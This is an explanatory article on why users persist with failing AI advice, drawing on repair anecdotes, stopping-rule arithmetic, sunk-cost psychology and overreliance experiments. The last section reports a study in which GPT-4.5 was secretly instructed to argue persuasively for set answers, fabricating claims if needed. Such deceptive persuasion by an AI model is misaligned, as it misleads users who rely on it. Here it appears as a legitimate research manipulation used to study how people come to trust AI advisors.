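# Why people keep following unreliable AI guidance, and when assistants should urge them to stop

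## What it means to persist too long with an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and gives step-by-step guidance in ordinary language. People use these programs to fix cars and code, deal with legal trouble and make sense of symptoms. The guidance often works, but when it doesn't, some users keep following one suggestion after another, long after a mechanic, lawyer or doctor would have been cheaper. Psychologists and economists studied such persistence well before chatbots existed, and engineers worked out decades ago when somebody repairing a machine should give up and call for service. Researchers know much less about whether an assistant can detect that its help has stopped working, or whether telling users would help them.

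The sun visor broke on a 2020 Chevrolet Tahoe. The owner's husband fitted a new one, and the next day the car flashed its warning lights and would not start. The couple turned to ChatGPT, which suggested that disturbed wiring can stop a car's electronic modules from working. According to The Autopian's *Here's Why You Shouldn't Blindly Trust AI For Car Repair*, the husband then disconnected the battery to reset the modules, and after that the car did nothing at all. Motor1's *Don't Use ChatGPT for Anything* puts the battery reset before the AI advice and says the couple then tried several AI-generated remedies without success. "We're ChatGPTing it, but I don't know if we're doing it right," the owner said in a TikTok video asking mechanics for help. Neither outlet found out what eventually happened to the car.

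The two accounts also don't mention anyone measuring the battery. It was nearly new, and Motor1 thought it was an unlikely cause. The Autopian's writer disagreed, arguing that a visor light left on overnight can drain a new battery and that an $8 multimeter would show it. When the same writer asked ChatGPT about the problem, the answer rated a drained battery as unlikely, but a reader who entered the same question got a list with a drained battery at the top.

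The couple had hit a stall (or stalled progress), a run of exchanges that brings the user no nearer to the goal. They did have good ground-truth feedback, meaning information from outside the conversation that shows whether the advice was right. After each fix, they could see whether the car started. But when it didn't, they learned only that the last fix had failed, not whether a similar one might work.

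### Three reasons for trying again

Continuing after several failures can be sensible. iFixit, a publisher of repair guides, announced its AI repair helper with a story from before the helper existed. The writer was stuck in Missouri in sub-zero cold with a wheel off a boat trailer, and made six trips for parts, repeatedly finding that they didn't fit, before learning that the axle took two different sizes of bearing. Continuing made sense, even though an onlooker might have advised giving up by the fourth trip, because the only mechanic open that Sunday had closed for lack of staff, the roadside service had sent someone who could only change tires, and every wrong part ruled out a size. The story comes from a company selling repair help and involves no AI, but it illustrates sensible persistence, in which a person continues because, given what they know, the next attempt is worth the effort.

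Other people persist because they overestimate how likely the advice is to be right. In a mechanic's video described by Motor1, a truck owner had a shop replace a cam sensor on advice from ChatGPT and the parts chain AutoZone, but the truck still had problems. When the mechanic offered to run a proper diagnosis, the owner insisted that the original advice must be correct, asked whether the shop was running a scam, and finally asked ChatGPT how to tell. This is overreliance, or following AI advice more than its accuracy warrants. The owner's behavior would have made sense if the advice had been correct.

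Escalation of commitment means putting more time, money or effort into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in, or because one chose it. The truck story, by contrast, doesn't require the owner to care about money already spent. Time, money or effort that no later choice can recover is a sunk cost. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who planned to get so much steel and concrete into the ground that no one "in their right mind" would stop the project. They call this reasoning irrational, however compelling it feels, because sunk costs have no bearing on the current decision. De-escalation means reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action.

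A conversation log would look much the same in all these cases: one question and suggestion after another. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes one student who persisted through 141 turns of ChatGPT errors while testing small variations in how to write a line of code. The study treats this as methodical probing, which it may have been, but it could also have been a very long stall. Across the undergraduates in the study, unintended or inconsistent answers were associated with a hazard ratio of 0.01 for disengaging from ChatGPT, where 1 means no difference and lower values mean longer use. But students who stay longer have more chances to run into errors, so the figure can't show that errors kept anyone using ChatGPT.

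One way to separate the motives is to imagine a newcomer who takes over the repair with the same information but has spent nothing on it. If the newcomer would also try again, and has the odds right, persisting is sensible. If the newcomer would try again only because they and the original user both overrate the advice, the problem is a mistaken belief. If the newcomer would stop but the original user wouldn't, the user is probably continuing because of what they have already spent.

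### When another attempt is worth its cost

A stopping rule is a rule that says when another attempt is no longer worth its cost. The simplest version compares two amounts:

chance of success × gain from success > cost of the attempt

While the left side is larger, try again. Past spending appears nowhere in it.

Suppose a dishwasher won't drain and its owner is working through an assistant's suggestions. There is a 60% chance that the assistant's approach targets the right fault. If it does, each attempt has a 40% chance of success; if not, every attempt will fail. Each attempt costs $15 of the owner's time, and success saves the $120 a technician would charge.

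Of 100 owners in this position, 60 would have a workable approach, and the first attempt would fix the dishwasher for 24 of them. Of the 76 whose dishwashers are still broken, 36 would have a workable approach, so the chance of having one falls from 60% to 36 in 76, or 47%. Repeating this calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Failures so far | Chance the approach is workable | Chance the next attempt succeeds | Expected gain from it | Cost |
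|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 24% | $28.80 | $15 |
| 1 | 47% | 19% | $22.74 | $15 |
| 2 | 35% | 14% | $16.83 | $15 |
| 3 | 24% | 10% | $11.75 | $15 |
| 4 | 16% | 7% | $7.81 | $15 |

After two failures, a third attempt is still worth slightly more than it costs. After three, the owner would be spending $15 to gain $11.75 on average, and should stop. The $45 already spent doesn't affect this decision, because the fourth attempt would still lose about $3 on average if the earlier ones had been free or had cost $450. The three failures matter as evidence about whether the approach works.

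Going one attempt past the rule is therefore a small mistake. On average, an owner who plans to quit after three failures ends up about $21 better off than one who calls the technician straight away. With a limit of eight failures, that advantage nearly disappears, and with a limit of ten, the owner ends up about $11 worse off than if they had called straight away.

*A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) considers an object hidden in one of several boxes. Each search has a cost, may miss the object even in the right box, and earns a reward if it succeeds. Ross proved that an optimal plan never stops while, for some box, the chance of success times the reward exceeds the cost of searching. If *p* is the chance that the object is in a box and *a* is the chance that a search of that box would find it if it is there, then a failed search lowers *p* to *p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ap*), the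 formula used for the table's second column. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds an "unsearchable" location, where the object may lie but no search can reach it, which corresponds to the 40% in the dishwasher owner's case.

Some AI advice can't succeed however long a user persists with it. *ChatGPT is almost as bad at home maintenance as I am* (Greenspun, 2023) describes a fridge that kept frosting up. ChatGPT blamed the defrost system, but a service technician found failed insulation between the fridge and freezer sides. Greenspun reckoned that following the advice would have meant spending about $500 on defrost parts that wouldn't have solved the problem. Assistants have improved a great deal since, but they can still make this kind of mistake, where the suggestion is close to the real fault but no amount of work on it will help.

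*Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) reaches the same rule for repairs. It describes a planner for faulty printers, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines that chooses at each step between repairing a part, making an observation and calling service. For each possible repair, the planner divides the chance of success by the cost. It calls service once all these ratios are below 1 divided by the price of the service call. With the dishwasher's figures, this is a rearrangement of the inequality above, and the planner also calls the technician after the third failure. None of this work involved an AI assistant, but the analogy is fairly close because an assistant's suggestions are candidate repairs.

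The weak point is the 60% and the 40%, which the dishwasher owner doesn't know. The formal definition in *Stopping Rule Problems* assumes that the person deciding when to stop knows the probabilities governing what they will see. The assistant's manner is a poor guide to those probabilities. One participant in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), who used chatbots for translation in a legal practice, said they give "wrong results in such a believable way" that it is difficult to tell which results are right.

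Errors about these numbers can make an owner persist much too long even when sunk costs play no part. An owner who starts out 90% sure that the approach is workable, and otherwise reasons flawlessly, will stop after six failures instead of three. An owner who treats each new suggestion as a fresh start and resets the chance to 60% does worse, always seeing $28.80 of expected gain for $15 and never stopping. In escalation, by contrast, the owner accepts that the fourth attempt will probably lose money but makes it anyway, so that the first $45 won't have been for nothing.

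McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that reacting to past spending is often reasonable, because it can carry information, affect a reputation or use up money and time needed for the alternatives. In the dishwasher case, the table already includes the information. The budget point still matters, because an owner who has spent the technician's fee on parts faces a different choice from one who hasn't. The philosopher Doody defends some honouring of sunk costs as a way to hide one's misfortunes from people who might want a reliable teammate, but that seems a weak reason when the owner is doing the repair alone. Gwern suggests in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that the bias may help individuals by encouraging them to learn. If the owner will know how to fix the next dishwasher, that counts as part of the gain and may justify a fourth attempt.

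*The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) simulated repeated investment decisions. Spending continued past the point where benefits equal costs, even though the model contained no decision error. So going past the sensible stopping point does not by itself show that a user is biased.

### Damage and information

Some attempts make things worse. Motor1 warned that repeatedly disconnecting a modern car's battery can interrupt communication between its modules or trigger a security lockout. The owner can account for this risk by adding the expected damage to the cost of each attempt. If every attempt on the dishwasher carries a 5% chance of doing $100 of harm, its cost rises from $15 to $20, and the owner should stop after the second failure. With a 10% chance of $150 of harm, the cost is $30, and even the first attempt isn't worth making.

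A failure can also raise the chance that the next attempt will work, by ruling out a possible cause, so the number of failures isn't enough to decide whether to continue. In the table, each failure only lowers that chance, because every attempt has the same target. Suppose instead that the 60% is spread evenly over three parts, and that replacing the faulty one is sure to work. The first replacement has a 20% chance of working, the second 25% and the third 33%, so the expected gain rises from $24 to $30 to $40, then drops to zero after a third failure. This owner should also make three attempts, but has the most reason to continue after the second failure.

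Ross gives a case in which a single search loses money on average but a series of searches makes money. Each search costs 50, and finding the object earns 100. There is a 40% chance that the object is in the first box, where a search always finds it. Otherwise it is in the second box, where each search has a 65% chance of finding it. A single search returns an average of 40 from the first box or 39 from the second, less than it costs. But a searcher who tries the first box and then, if it is empty, searches the second up to twice gains about 2 on average, because an empty first box means the object must be in the second. A user following a plan like this can seem to be wasting money if each attempt is judged separately.

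Often the best next step is a check rather than another repair. Heckerman and colleagues count an observation as valuable only if it lowers the expected cost of everything that follows. Suppose the dishwasher owner could pay $8, the price of The Autopian's multimeter, to learn for certain whether the approach is workable. After three failures, there is a 24% chance that it is. If so, the owner should keep trying until the machine drains, for an average profit of $82.50. The check is therefore worth about $20, even though another attempt without it is worth less than its cost. It would have been worth even more before the first attempt.

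### Three ways to stop

Stopping can mean ending the task, changing the method or handing the problem to a person. An owner can end the task by living with a noisy fan or throwing the appliance out. Ending the task is reasonable when the fault is small, but not when the owner needs the Tahoe to get to work.

Changing the method means keeping the goal but dropping the failing approach. According to Motor1, professional mechanics usually scan for stored error codes before they touch the wiring when diagnosing an electrical fault. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, calculate the value of changing a device's set-up to see what happens. If a computer can't print over the network, for example, printing locally helps to show whether the network is at fault. A user who changes method may well keep using the assistant but ask it a different question. Abandonment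 means deciding to stop using the assistant for the current task, which differs from both changing the method and giving up the product altogether. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* found that even consequential errors did not significantly change use among people who felt that AI had made them more capable. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investing advice said, "It isn't supposed to be reliable." That can be a fair judgement of the tool, but a user who holds it can still get stuck on a particular task.

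Handing over a problem means paying, or at least asking, someone who can inspect the thing itself. A referral is a recommendation to consult a human professional or service. Consumer Reports suggests that people replace fridge gaskets themselves and perhaps leave electronic connections to professionals, so some referrals would come before the first attempt. ConsumerAffairs' *I used ChatGPT to help diagnose my truck repair* recommends using the assistant to understand a problem and a mechanic to confirm it, because ChatGPT cannot measure a brake pad or hear a noise. The earlier work can still be useful after the handover. For example, iFixit's helper asks users what they have already tried and then helps them post the question to a forum of human repairers.

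The repair models assume that service is always available and always works. The writer in Missouri could count on neither, which changes the calculation. With the same odds as for the dishwasher, a sixth attempt after five failures makes sense if success is worth more than about $360, and a family stranded in the cold could easily value it at more than that.

An assistant could help by urging the user to stop, making a referral, or abstaining, which means declining to give advice on a particular question. It could also fail to warn a user whose conversation has stalled (a missed stall) or warn one who would have succeeded by going on (a false alarm). Even an ideal rule produces false alarms. Of the owners told to stop after a third failure, 24% have a workable approach and would eventually succeed. They may remember the warning as bad advice, even though continuing isn't worthwhile on average.

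The evidence needs to address two questions. The first is why people continue past the point where a rule like this would have them stop. They may estimate badly, be attached to what they have already spent, or have no rule at all. In *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, a laboratory study of marketing budgets, ambiguous feedback led people to escalate their commitment, and having a standard for judging the feedback reduced the effect. The second question is whether a warning from the assistant would get people to stop at a better point. Few trials appear to have directly tested such warnings after repeated failure, so much of the answer has to come from experiments and records made for other purposes.

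## Experiments on escalation of commitment without AI

Psychologists usually study escalation by asking people to make investment decisions on paper. None of the experiments below involved an AI assistant, so they bear on the stalled user only by analogy. But an experimenter can change what somebody has already spent and leave the rest of the situation alone, which nobody can do with a conversation log. That makes these studies the obvious place to look for a mechanism. (Researchers have also put the best-known task to AI models themselves, but that tests the adviser and not the user.)

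### Staw's investment task

In the task that started the field, the participant is in charge of money at a company whose income is falling. The participant must put $10 million of extra product development funding into either consumer products or industrial products. The scenario then moves ahead five years, and the participant learns how both product lines have done and divides another $20 million between them in any proportion.

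In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had some business students choose between two business lines and told others that somebody else had already chosen. Some students in each group then read that the chosen line had become profitable while the other kept losing money, and the rest read the reverse. Students who had picked the failing line themselves gave it far more money than students who had inherited it, and more than students gave to a successful line they had picked themselves. By any forward-looking rule, it shouldn't matter who made the first choice, because the two lines have the same prospects either way.

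Later attempts to replicate this result have been less successful. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), translated Staw's text into Polish and gave it to a sample 1.5 times the size of the original, keeping 365 people after excluding those who rushed or took far too long. Who had made the first choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.83), and people who had chosen a failing line themselves didn't differ detectably from the rest either (p = 0.70). Participants put more money into whichever line was doing better.

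Staw had asked the people who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left that step out because the hypothesis doesn't mention it and because writing about a choice also helps people remember it. That's reasonable, but it complicates the comparison, because if escalation comes from defending one's own judgment, the written defense may trigger it. The good or bad results also accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in how people split the money, which is a little worrying. Perhaps many participants weren't very engaged, although only 11% took the lazy option of splitting it evenly.

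Other replications fall in between. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, partly supported Staw's finding. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used experimental economics methods and found that people react differently to bad news when it means a financial loss and they chose the investment themselves. Białek and colleagues list earlier studies that found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in marketing ones, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. Responsibility probably makes people escalate in some settings, but nobody yet knows which, so it would be rash to assume that it is making any particular person with a broken car escalate.

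### Theater tickets, ski trips and an obsolete plane

Staw's task mixes money already spent with responsibility for spending it. The ten experiments in Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) focused on the money.

Their most dramatic result came from asking people to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into an aircraft that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling one that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money to finish their own. Another 60 people read about the same rival, but in their version the company hadn't started its plane, and an employee was proposing to spend its last $1 million of research funds on one. Only 10 of them agreed. The researchers also tried raising the price of the new project to $10 million, in case people thought that a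 $1 million plane would be shoddy. Again, 10 out of 60 agreed.

In the theater study, which used real money, the first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theater were randomly assigned to pay $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly. Everyone held the same tickets once they had paid, so the price shouldn't have affected whether they went.

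The study is clever, but its evidence is thin. After the researchers excluded six people who had bought as couples, no group had more than 19 members, and the discount made no significant difference in the overall analysis. The gap in the first half of the season was significant only in one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. A $2 discount also had as much effect as a $7 one, which is odd if people respond to how much they have spent.

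The ski-trip question has a different problem, which is that people answered it much the same way when they had spent nothing. In the original version, respondents had bought a $100 trip to Michigan and then a $50 trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more, before noticing that both fell on the same weekend. Michigan was chosen by 33 of them and Wisconsin by 28. In a later version, a radio station was giving the trip away, and 44 out of 86 respondents still took the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer treated the comparison as a test of personal involvement and drew no firm conclusion. It could equally mean that people took the higher price as a sign of a better holiday. The researchers also put the original question to another 181 students, to see whether economics courses helped. The courses made no difference, but only 61 of these students chose Michigan, about a third, compared with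 more than half of the first group.

### How large the effect is

A meta-analysis of monetary sunk costs, covering about 100 effect sizes from research between 1976 and 2013, found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. The average was 0.58 for using something already paid for, such as a ticket, and 0.44 for putting more into an unfinished project, which is closer to a stalled repair. The difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. An effect of 0.44 means, roughly, that a random person who has already spent money would outspend a random person who hasn't about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The tendency is real, but much smaller than the gap in the plane story.

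The same analysis found that a ticket's price influences people less as time passes, whereas in unfinished projects the effect was larger when a long time separated the first decision from the later one. Familiarity with economics didn't reliably protect people from the effect. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) compared the many suggested causes of escalation and the theories behind them. Gwern takes the results to mean that escalation is several phenomena, some caused by people protecting their image and others simply by a lack of information or alternatives.

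The averages rest heavily on hypothetical scenarios, and results can differ in behavioral tasks. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect when they answered the traditional questions and a reversed effect when they made choices in a behavioral task. In a computer treasure hunt that Friedman and colleagues ran in 2007, players paid to sail to islands and to dig there. Most ignored the cost of the voyage in deciding whether to keep digging. This task is about the closest in this literature to hunting for a fault, so it's awkward that the effect largely disappeared there.

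Białek and colleagues also cite evidence on the other side, in which doctors continued an unsuccessful treatment that they weren't willing to start on another patient with identical symptoms. This comparison is close to the newcomer test for separating sunk costs from mistaken beliefs, and the result points to sunk costs.

### Why spent money might matter

Staw attributed escalation to self-justification, meaning that people invest more to avoid admitting that their first choice was a mistake. If so, people should escalate less when someone else made that choice. Arkes and Blumer found some support for this when they rewrote the plane story to be about "Acme Airlines" instead of "you." The share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. But only 5% would have had Acme start such a plane, so most of the effect remained even when respondents had no choice of their own to justify.

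Loss framing can explain escalation even when pride isn't involved. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Someone who is already behind would therefore feel a recovery keenly but another small loss only a little. Arkes and Blumer mention a finding that long shots at the racetrack are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors are losing.

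The dishwasher owner shows how this could reverse a decision. After three failures, the owner has lost $45. A fourth attempt has about a 10% chance of leaving the owner $60 ahead overall, counting the money saved on a technician, and about a 90% chance of leaving the owner $60 behind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a gain feels as good as the square root of its size, and a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good. Stopping then scores −13.4 and trying again scores −13.2, so the owner tries again. An owner who disregarded the $45 would score stopping at 0 and the fourth attempt at about −6, and would call the technician. On this account, it doesn't matter who chose the repair, as long as the owner feels the $45 as a loss.

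Arkes and Blumer favored a third idea, that people hate to seem wasteful. They asked respondents to imagine cooking two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and then having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. Neither choice could recover any money, so gambling to recover a loss can't explain the preference. Another question asked respondents to imagine owning a printing company and being offered a superb press for $10,000 by a bankrupt competitor. The offer was accepted by 77% of those told they had just bought new trucks but only 53% of those told they had just bought a new press, even though it promised the same proportional improvement. Some explained that they already had a good new press. Aversion to waste can therefore make people turn down a better tool as well as keep using a bad one. *Revisiting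 the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced two of the three studies it tested.

The radar-proof plane was 90% finished, so respondents may have cared about how little work was left and not about the $10 million already spent. Researchers including Conlon and Garland have varied the two separately, and in those studies nearness to completion had a strong effect and sunk cost had none. This weakens the plane story as evidence about sunk costs. It also makes some of the behavior look more sensible, because an almost finished project usually holds fewer surprises than one that nobody has started.

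Finally, people may continue because they expect to succeed. Arkes and Blumer asked separate groups to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. People with about $9 million already in the project gave it 41 on average, and people with nothing in it gave it 34. That difference seems far too small to explain why 85% of one group said yes and 17% of the other. Arkes and Blumer also couldn't tell whether optimism had led to the decision or followed from it, and later evidence suggests that people raise their estimates after deciding to invest.

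Expecting success can be rational. McAfee and colleagues, whom Gwern quotes, point out that past investment is irrelevant to a rational decision only if the chance of finishing stays exactly constant as spending continues. Past spending is a reason to continue if that chance rises, and a reason to stop if it falls, as it does for the dishwasher owner.

### What has reduced escalation

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways of making people more responsive to bad news. Two of the three most effective were making a bad outcome less threatening and setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if the project missed them. The third, according to the summary in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix), was telling people that others would judge them on how they made the decision. Telling people that others would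 judge them on the result of their first investment increased their commitment. Asking for a detailed outline of the pros and cons, which is probably common advice, wasn't among the methods that worked.

Pala and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which business students backed a discounting strategy for a supermarket chain and then learned that it was doing badly. Before deciding how much more to invest, some students saw a list of factors that affect the business. Others saw a causal loop diagram, which shows how such factors influence one another. The rest got no help.

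| Help after the bad news | Average investment before | Average investment after |
|---|---|---|
| None | €774,000 | €624,000 |
| List of factors | €747,000 | €489,000 |
| Causal loop diagram | €760,000 | €433,000 |

All three groups cut their spending, including the one without an aid, so it is hard to describe any of them as escalating. The aids changed only how much people cut, and even that effect is uncertain because the overall difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061) and the diagram did not significantly outperform the plain list.

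Information alone may do less than this suggests. Pala and colleagues summarize experiments by Boulding and colleagues (1997) on failing new products, in which better information didn't reduce escalation because managers distorted it to justify continuing. Handing the decision to someone else worked better, as did committing to a predetermined stopping rule. Managers who thought they could control the uncertainties kept escalating. Pala and colleagues specifically praise the stopping rule that managers were given, not the version they wrote themselves, although self-set targets did help in Simonson and Staw's experiment.

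A budget is a simple limit of this kind, and its usefulness depends on the estimate used to set it. Heath's 1995 research on mental budgets found the opposite of escalation. Once people went over their budget, they quit because of what they had already spent, which can be just as mistaken. For the dishwasher with three equally likely faulty parts, where each attempt costs $15, a $30 budget would stop the owner just before the attempt most likely to work.

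Studies of changing the decision maker have had mixed results. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested the idea in a working organization rather than a laboratory, and found conditional support for separating the first decision from the later ones. It found no support for another popular prescription, lowering the risk that comes with failure, even though Simonson and Staw had success with making failure less threatening. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) also got mixed results when they re-examined the change of responsibility. These results aren't surprising, because a new decision maker is in the same position as someone in Staw's inherited-choice condition. If that condition makes no difference, as in the Polish replication, changing the decision maker shouldn't either. It might still help because a new person may know more.

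### Carrying the findings over to an AI assistant

Staw's participants committed millions of dollars at a time, while someone asking an assistant for another idea spends a minute or two. The closest research concerns entrapment, in which people suffer small, continuous losses while they wait for something. Arkes and Blumer borrow the example of a person who has waited so long for a bus that taking a cab would make the whole wait pointless. They also pass on an objection from Northcraft and Wolf, who noted that the bus becomes more likely to come the longer the person waits, so continuing to wait may be rational. An assistant's answers don't follow a schedule, though, so a long wait doesn't give the user reason to think the right one is due.

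It isn't clear that a few minutes of typing would make people much more likely to continue. Time is harder to track than money, which should weaken any sunk-cost effect, and the meta-analysis excluded studies of time or effort unless they put a price on it. It is therefore safer to predict that escalation begins when the user buys something, such as the $500 of defrost parts that Greenspun would have needed to follow ChatGPT's advice. Prompts that take little effort could still cause trouble, because budgets restrain people who know how much they have spent, and hardly anyone counts prompts.

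Responsibility is also split between the user and the assistant. The user chooses the assistant and describes the problem, but the assistant comes up with the fix. If self-justification matters, the user has a reason to defend the choice of assistant but little reason to defend any particular suggestion, since the assistant can be blamed for that. Such a user would readily drop each failed idea and then ask the same assistant for another. This would look flexible, and an experiment that recorded only whether people switched suggestions would miss their continued commitment to the assistant.

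How an assistant explains a failure could also affect whether people keep following its advice. Pala and colleagues list research by Staw and Ross in which people invested less when they learned that a setback came from a flaw in the project itself. An assistant that blames every failure on a new outside cause, such as a bad part or an unusual model, might have the opposite effect.

Fluent replies could keep people going by making them feel close to finishing. In the plane experiment's story, the company really was 90% finished. A user has no such figure, only a confident paragraph about what will fix the problem, which reads much the same on the ninth attempt as on the first. If people treat that confidence as a sign of progress, they will feel close to the end whether or not they are. This seems the most worrying of the ways these findings might carry over to AI, because completion effects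 held up better than sunk-cost effects when researchers separated the two. But those researchers varied actual completion, and it is a guess that apparent completion would have the same effect.

Some AI users should be less prone to escalation than Staw's participants because they get more frequent feedback. Staw's participants got a single report after five imaginary years, while someone using AI to fix a broken machine may see a failure every ten minutes. Pala and colleagues count repeated failure among the kinds of feedback that reduce investment. Given this and the earlier finding that ambiguous feedback encourages escalation, we would expect more escalation where results are slow or hard to read, as with a legal argument or a vague symptom, and less where they are quick and clear, as with a car that won't start.

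The table gives one prediction in each direction for every explanation. None of the experiments described here tested them with an AI assistant.

| Explanation | An AI user should persist more when | An AI user should persist less when |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | they have defended the assistant to somebody | the assistant takes the blame for the failed advice |
| Loss framing | they have already paid for parts | they compare only the costs still to come |
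| Reluctance to waste | stopping makes the work so far useless | a technician can use their notes |
| Nearness to completion | replies make the fix sound close | the assistant states how much is still unknown |
| Expectation of success | they overrate the assistant | they know how often it solves this kind of problem |

Several of these would be cheap to test. To turn the newcomer test into an experiment, a researcher could have people work with an assistant until they stall, then randomly either let them continue or pass the whole conversation to someone with the same goal and the same money left. If both groups went on equally long, and too long, it would be wrong to warn them about sunk costs and more sensible to tell them how poor the odds were.

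## Experiments in which people repeatedly receive wrong AI advice

Somebody who doesn't know that an assistant's advice has been wrong has little reason to stop following it. Researchers have tested this by giving people deliberately wrong AI advice and recording how often they accept it. Unlike the escalation experiments, these involve real AI assistants. But participants couldn't quit the task, and each question was new, so nobody spent hours stuck on one problem. The results are direct evidence about overreliance on AI but apply to long stalls only by analogy.

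### An advisor that is never right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran the four experiments that most closely match a stalled user's situation. In Experiment 1, students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size.

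Each student then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with "an advisor." This was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, making things up if necessary. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged a little over one. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and saw the correct answer.

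The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. These conversations covered questions the student had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly, so that the feedback would make an impression. The fifth conversation, which served as the test, covered a question the student was unsure about. The advisor always disagreed with the student's first answer in this conversation, and it argued for the right answer in about half of cases, regardless of its track record.

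Of the 123 students in the analysis, the always-right advisor persuaded 95% in that last conversation, the half-right advisor 80%, and the never-right advisor 61%. The students did learn from the feedback, but not nearly enough. They were so unsure of their first answers that the researchers estimate about 40% would have switched by chance. When a question has only two answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer. A student who expected the never-right advisor to keep being wrong would never have agreed with it.

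When the never-right advisor disagreed with the student, agreement with it fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations, then jumped to that 61% on the last question. Jones and colleagues attribute the jump to students knowing little about that question. That seems right, and it's bad news for anyone facing an unfamiliar fault, because the distrust these students had learned protected them least when they had no answer of their own. They knew the advisor was unreliable, rating their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7.

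### Taking the feedback away

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students, who didn't see the correct answers. The always-right advisor persuaded 90% of them in the last conversation, the half-right advisor 88% and the never-right advisor 89%. Being wrong every time made no detectable difference to how often an advisor persuaded students, and agreement showed no upward or downward trend over the five conversations.

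In the earlier conversations, which were about questions the students felt sure of, the never-right advisor persuaded 53% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the always-right one. In the exit survey, students also reported that the never-right advisor had said wrong things more often. None of this carried over to the last question. The researchers suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

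Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. Experiment 3 dealt with this by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using a last question that the student had answered correctly and felt surest about (95% confident on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students had no conversation and got only a one-line hint telling them which answer was correct.

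| Experiment | People deciding | Feedback | Persuaded by always-right advisor | By half-right advisor | By never-right advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
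| 4, AI advisor | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

According to the paper's abstract, people who had feedback trusted helpful models more than unhelpful ones ("67% vs 21%"), while without feedback an unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and a helpful one 38%. All four numbers come only from the conversations in Experiment 3, and they are much lower than the figures from the first two experiments because students were defending answers they felt sure about. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that errors make people more trusting.

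Feedback was associated with a 28-point drop in agreement with the never-right advisor between Experiments 1 and 2, and a similar 27-point drop in Experiment 3. By the end of Experiment 3, the students who had seen the advisor fail four times no longer followed it significantly more often than chance.

Feedback also made students more likely to accept wrong advice from an advisor that had been right before. In the last conversation of Experiment 3, 67% of students who had seen the advisor proved right four times were talked out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those whose advisor had been just as accurate but who had received no feedback. Most people's experience of AI assistants is probably closer to four correct answers in a row than to four errors. A user whose assistant has fixed the last ten problems has good reason to trust it on the eleventh, and will probably take longer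 to notice that it can't fix this one.

Overall, 42% of students gave way after a conversation and 17% after a hint, which helps to show what the conversation itself adds. A good record made both more persuasive, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much. So people may simply learn whether a source tends to be right, as they would with a weather forecast, and a fluent explanation may then persuade them further. If so, feedback has to counter the explanation as well as the advice.

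### People as advisors

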